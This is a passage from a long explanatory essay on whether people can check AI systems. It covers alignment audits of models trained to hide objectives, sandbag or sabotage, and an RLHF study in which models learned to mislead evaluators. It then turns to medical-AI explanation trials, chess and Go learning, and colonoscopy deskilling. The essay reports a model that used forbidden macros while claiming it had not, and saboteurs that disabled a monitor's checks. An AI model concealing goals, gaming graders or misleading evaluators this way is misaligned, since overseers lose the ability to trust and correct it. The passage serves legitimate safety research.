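Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 features that were most active in the replica just before it answered. One was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. These habits have little in common except that the invented paper lists them all. The feature was also active on the documents about that paper. In the original Llama model, however, it responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms, so a label based on that text would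 not have looked suspicious. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped auditors who did not.

### Repeating the audit with AI agents

An AI agent can repeat an audit from scratch, which people cannot do once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same challenge to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this challenge while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

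Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the Oxford documents. The researchers worry that sparse autoencoders may work partly as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns a layer's activity into a short text, and another copy tries to recover the activity from that text. Training rewards the pair only for accurate reconstruction, so the text need not be true. Because it often contains false details, the researchers look for themes that recur. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the autoencoder's text described the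 chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

Agents with this tool could find the objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with the new tool, four to five times the rate without it, so most runs still failed. The agents also benefited from earlier work on this model, which had located a feature for reward model bias just before the model's midpoint. The researchers applied the tool there. When they applied it to a later layer, the text mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

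Agents that could search only the early training data did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, where they expected bad behaviour to start, and missed the Oxford documents.

### Internal tools compared with better questions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models to conceal it in two ways, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

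| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing the user's message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

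The three best tools in the table use another model to write a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The agent often used them badly or not at all. Encouraging the models to be honest made the agent do worse, because they reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

Tools that used the models' internals gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they could make a difference in particular cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the tools that wrote varied prompts each succeeded in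 15.

An internal tool can find relevant evidence that the agent doesn't understand. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Its features pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent asked only general questions about code. Like the doctors who recognised the danger in the asthma rule, an auditor has to know what a clue might mean. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do this better. But on the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. These results give little reason to expect that an audit would find a well-concealed objective.

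Auditors can also accuse harmless models. Marks and colleagues' teams investigated only one model, which had a concealed objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which had learned to hide their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly accused all three harmless ones. When the rules also let them train the models, they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

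### Would the same methods find a natural objective?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviours in a model that no efficient test can detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a related barrier cannot arise when an attacker plants a behaviour only through the labels on training examples. In that case, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn what triggers the behaviour. In practice, a defender may not notice the behaviour or be able to obtain the examples.

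These results concern deliberate attacks, but developers also worry about objectives that arise by accident. Tests on planted objectives help with these only if the two kinds are similar. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same few harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still detected a habit much more easily after some kinds of training than after others. The habit was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real problems arise.

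Planting a behaviour can also make a test too hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the training used to plant behaviours often damaged a model's general abilities. A tool that translates a layer's activity into likely next words tended to work worse on the damaged models. Success rates on planted behaviours could therefore overstate or understate how well a tool would work on a model that developed a problem naturally.

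In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and other surprising behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled it into treating the inputs as the limits of the range.

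The researchers then gave an AI agent many such conversations and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better when it could use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about the model's internal activity. The tools usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never connected the two. Making the edit and rerunning the model would have answered the question, just as changing one entry in a patient's record could have exposed the asthma rule. Internal tools might still help auditors who do not yet know which behaviour to look for, which this experiment did not test.

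### Audits before release

AI companies now audit their most capable models before releasing them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's process on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. One model was supposed to repair a safety monitor but disabled its checks instead. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher correctly identified all five models within two hours.

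The automated system's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The system had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. None of the three had been trained to hide from auditors, so the test was much easier than the one Marks and colleagues set.

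Audits of real models have also traced some problems to their causes. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder and found that the model seemed to treat the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered. This led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

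Another audit found behaviour much like the planted objective. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The natural language autoencoder described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. That description could be wrong, but anyone who read the code could see that the line was false.

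A model that passes an audit may still behave differently later. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

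## Doctors checking AI diagnoses with and without explanations

A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis usually has only a few minutes to check it and no way to look inside the system, while an auditor can spend days on one model. Regulators have hoped that explanations would make up for this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

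Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and chest X-rays. For every patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

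The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI and got 73.0% of these judgements right. For the next six, they also saw a model's ratings. Three of these cases used a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate, and the other three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Another rated overweight patients as having heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see an explanation as well.

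| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations reduced the harm from biased advice by about 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The Hospitalist reports that biased advice mainly reduced specificity, meaning clinicians accepted more diagnoses that patients did not have.

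The explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the rating. For one patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap covered part of the lung. The model biased by age highlighted bones instead, because bone density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such highlights were obvious and expected participants to notice them.

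The participants were answering a web survey, and their median age was 34. More experienced clinicians might have done better, but experience only partly protects doctors from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

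### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap shows which parts of an image affected a network's output, but not how the network used them. A highlight on the lung might reflect fluid, a chest drain or the look of images from one hospital's scanner, as in the X-ray models that relied on shortcuts. Clinicians who saw highlighted bones had to work out that bone density indicates age, and that the model was probably using age to predict pneumonia.

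The simplest highlighting method calculates a slope for each pixel:

highlight = change in the output ÷ small change in the pixel's brightness

Suppose one tiny model computes its pneumonia score as 3 × p1 + p2, where p1 and p2 are the brightness of two pixels, and a second model computes it as −3 × p1 + p2. The slopes for the two pixels are 3 and 1 in the first model, and −3 and 1 in the second. A heatmap that shows only the size of each slope looks the same for both models, even though brightening the first pixel raises the pneumonia score in one and lowers it in the other.

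Worse, some highlighting methods produce maps that barely depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

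In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the true labels, its maps can't explain how the images relate to the labels. A doctor could not learn anything about diagnosis from a map that would look the same if the diagnoses had been assigned at random.

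Plain slope maps and maps from a popular method called GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Two other methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even after the researchers randomised every layer. Those maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

Results for some methods were harder to judge by eye. One of these multiplies each pixel's slope by its brightness, so a black pixel, which has a brightness of 0, gets a highlight of 0 whatever the network's parameters are. A white digit on a black background will therefore stand out even in the map of a random network. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the highlights no longer matched the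 original map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the original test depend on the task. In its new tasks, each image contained several objects, but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain slope maps both passed the modified test, so a method that fails the original test may still be useful for other tasks. However, nobody knows what the correct map for a real network should look like, so a map that seems sensible to a doctor may still be wrong.

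The highlights in the clinicians' experiment moved from the lungs to the bones when the researchers used a biased model, so unresponsive maps are unlikely to explain its result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, also describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction and 88.5% accurate when they also saw highlights, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The highlights came from SmoothGrad, which averages slope maps over noisy copies of an image. Its maps had changed as they should when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels.

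### Readable models and large mistakes

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether such models help people notice mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied each fact about the apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. It used either eight facts or only two, the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the fixed numbers, while others saw only the predicted price.

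As the researchers expected, participants who saw the amounts in the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because its predictions were better on average than their own estimates.

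The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their prediction was much too high. Participants who saw this figure could have worked out that bathrooms accounted for $1,050,000 of the predicted price. Yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than participants who were not shown how the model worked. The result was the same in a second experiment with new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

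Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that certain apartments were unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings almost disappeared.

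These participants were not property experts, and in the first two experiments they received a flat $2.50 however well they did. They also used the model to make a series of quick decisions, whereas Caruana and colleagues could study their pneumonia model's graphs at length. A hospital could therefore benefit from having specialists inspect a readable model before anyone uses it, even if the doctors who later use it are no better at noticing its errors.

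### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Some explanations do reduce over-reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the argument is that checking is worthwhile when:

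chance that the advice is wrong × value of correcting it > effort of checking

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also explained its suggestion by drawing a coloured line along the route. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

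In one experiment, participants received a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved. If 20% of the AI's suggestions are wrong and checking always corrects them, each check is worth an average of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents with the large one. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, as the argument predicts.

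Explanations helped only when they saved enough effort. The coloured line did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve alone, and it made no clear difference at 25 by 25. It did reduce over-reliance at 50 by 50. Written directions, which participants had to trace through the maze themselves, worked no better than a suggestion without an explanation. When the researchers made the line turn blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

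People could use the coloured line to check the AI's answer, because if the line reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit must be right, however the AI found it. A clinician given a heatmap over the lungs still has to do the original task, interpreting the X-ray, to check whether the patient has pneumonia. This is probably why explanations helped in the hardest mazes but did little for the clinicians. An explanation that pointed a doctor to a decisive laboratory result might work more like the line in the maze.

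### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

An explanation can also make checking harder if training has rewarded whatever persuades people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human approval. The study used two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

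The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on people's careful ratings of similar answers and the other on public votes comparing chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programming model. They had noticed that people usually judged a program by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

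People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
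|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful ratings | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of answers that people approved rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share that were correct barely changed. After the model was trained on careful ratings, readers judged its answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they had not become lazier. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests.

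Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The programming model began to write more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

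This is Goodhart's law with human judgement as the proxy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the original problem seems to have come from what the training rewarded.

A tool for detecting deception inside models did little better than chance here, although it had reached an AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code. This result adds to the doubts about relying on tests with planted behaviour.

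The models were tiny by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The reward for programs was crude, though it agreed with human judgements almost as well as two people agreed with each other. The experiment shows that ordinary training for human approval can make errors harder to catch, but not how often this happens in current models.

### Doctors working with language models

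Language models can give doctors a fluent argument for a diagnosis, which may be more persuasive than a heatmap. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most research has measured the accuracy of the models' diagnoses and neglected how their explanations affect doctors' decisions.

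Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the trial's 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received correct suggestions, while the other received some suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

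About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The comparison group received correct advice, which could have raised its scores and accounted for some of the gap. A third group without AI would have shown whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none.

Doctors may be more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment between the notes of doctors who had PreA and those who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart. Copying PreA's assessments should have made the notes differ, so this is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers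 did not insert errors to see whether the doctors would catch them.

Doctors who use AI often do no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

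According to *AI Consilium*, physicians in a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues managed patients' care better with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. Physicians using AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone in either trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of this evidence comes from written cases, in which someone else has already gathered the relevant information. The AI's advantage may be smaller when a doctor sees a patient and has to decide what to ask and examine.

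If a doctor reviews an AI system's diagnoses, the number of correct ones is:

final correct diagnoses = AI's correct diagnoses + errors the doctor corrects − correct diagnoses the doctor overturns

If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor who corrects five of its ten errors but overturns eight correct diagnoses ends up with 87 correct. If the AI is right in 98 cases, the doctor can correct at most two errors, and overturning three correct diagnoses would outweigh correcting both. This count treats all mistakes as equally serious, though preventing one death may justify several unnecessary tests. But as models improve, doctors need to be more selective about when to overrule them. A warning that a particular case is unusual, like the note about the odd apartments, may therefore help more than an explanation of every diagnosis.

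## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

In the medical trials, doctors consulted AI systems to diagnose particular patients. People can also study a system's answers to do better without it later. Chess is a good test of this because programs have been stronger than the best players for decades and a player's moves are easy to score.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program built by DeepMind. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it could have found ideas that human players had missed. The researchers had to find these ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network and then test whether people could use them.

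### Looking for an idea inside the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and which side is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to explore a tree of moves and replies. The finished tree contains the line of play AlphaZero chose and many it rejected.

Schut and colleagues assumed that the idea behind a plan corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. At each position, the activity of one layer is a long list of numbers, z. A direction is another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the position shows the idea. If the idea motivated the plan, the score should be higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for the v that makes

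|v1| + |v2| + |v3| + ...

as small as possible, on the condition that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here z⁺(t) is the activity after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻(t) is the activity at the same point of the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Keeping the sum small favours a v with few non-zero entries, as the sparsity penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. A v of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs a rule against that, such as a minimum gap between the scores.

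Suppose a layer has only two numbers, each line is two moves long and the minimum gap is 2. The activity is (5, 1) and then (6, 3) on the chosen line, and (3, 2) and then (4, 2) on the rejected one. With v = (1, 0), the chosen line scores 5 and 6 and the rejected line scores 3 and 4, a gap of 2 after each move. With v = (0, 1), the chosen line scores 1 after the first move and the rejected line scores 2, so this direction fails. The direction (2, 1) also separates the lines, but the method picks (1, 0) because its entries add up to 1 instead of 3.

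The researchers searched two layers, each with 16,384 numbers. They compared the chosen line with several rejected ones, but one position still gives far fewer than 16,384 inequalities. Many directions will therefore satisfy the condition, and some will describe only that position.

The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

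### Keeping ideas that are teachable and new

The researchers first checked whether another network could learn each idea. To find examples of an idea, they searched for other positions where the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The network they taught was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that picked the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas.

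Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less. However, training on examples of one idea also made students better at unrelated positions, so some of the benefit may have come from studying instructive positions in general.

The researchers then checked whether the idea was missing from human games. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and worked out a set of basic directions that described the activity in each. They tried to rebuild v from each set:

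novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept v only if this was positive for every number of basic directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score depends on what appears in human games, which is not quite the same as what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

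### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, giving the same position as the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

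Human players already knew about provoking a weakness like this. More surprisingly, a few moves later White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop, giving up 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count. White still has the better position because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and would be losing without that weakness.

Another puzzle for the same idea starts with a quiet queen move. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn near its own king to gain space, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that the two puzzles have no obvious common feature. Their best description is that the idea uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces.

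One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this idea before training and two of four new ones afterwards. If the improvement was learning, the grandmaster learned something that nobody has managed to put into words.

### The test with four grandmasters

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four ideas, with different ideas for each player. They first solved four puzzles per idea on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same ideas. The researchers never told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

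| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Published change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

The published change for the fourth player fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. Either way, the four players together went from solving 25% of the puzzles to nearly half.

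The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but by the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with that average and that mix of gains and losses must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The evidence for a real gain is therefore moderate, whereas a standard error of 0.12 would have made chance a very unlikely explanation.

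There was also no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, but with so few puzzles, the last round could have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may have realised that the puzzles rewarded strange-looking moves and started searching for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. A second group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned the particular ideas or just got better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

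The researchers used the activity inside AlphaZero's network to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters saw only moves. Nobody has tested whether puzzles chosen this way help people more than ordinary AlphaZero games would.

### Better and more original moves in Go

Go offers much more data than four grandmasters can. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed by 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman program:

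quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own best move a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the quality of the player's move is 97. Average quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from that of every earlier game. After 2016, these new moves came earlier in the game than the previous trend predicted, and they were better. Before then, they had scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs arrived, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09.

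Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues excluded these, the rest showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. It rose even when players were replying to a move that departed from the program's best line. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, as if those games had come first. This hardly changed the increase in novelty, so players were not simply repeating sequences the programs had discovered.

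These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they do not show that players understood why the programs played as they did. A player can pick up a general habit from a program and apply it to new positions without being able to justify it.

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), analyzed 1.3 million moves and concluded that professional Go players began to decide more like AI after they could observe its reasoning as well as its moves. Decision quality then improved significantly for players with access to AI programs but not for those without. The players without access are the closest thing to a control group in the Go research, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

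Players could use Leela Zero, an open program, with a display called Lizzie that showed its reasoning, which here means the lines it was considering and its estimated chances of winning, not the computation inside the network. The essayist Karlsson doubts that seeing this reasoning explains the improvement. Players may have learned by testing their own ideas. With a program at home, a player can try a move, see the estimated chance of winning fall and play out the reply that exploits the mistake. Players could not do this with AlphaGo's published games. Because they gained the display and the chance to experiment at the same time, it is hard to separate the two effects using their game records.

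Copying probably helped as well. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes a study of nearly 750,000 moves in which players made better decisions when they used strategies AI had suggested. On this evidence, Go players learned mostly by copying a program's moves and testing their own against it, without needing to interpret its parameters.

### When doctors returned to working without AI

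After working with AI, other experts have done worse without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, after which the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors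 would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

This was an observational study, and the patients in the two periods were not the same. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, which can happen when an unusually good period ends. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

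The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. One explanation for the low figure is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI had made doctors worse at unaided examinations, and that the same effect may have exaggerated AI's benefits in the earlier trials.

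If AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and the second period included only about 39 examinations with AI per doctor, which seems too few to erase their skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same, so the study gives no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

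A larger study has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

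| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
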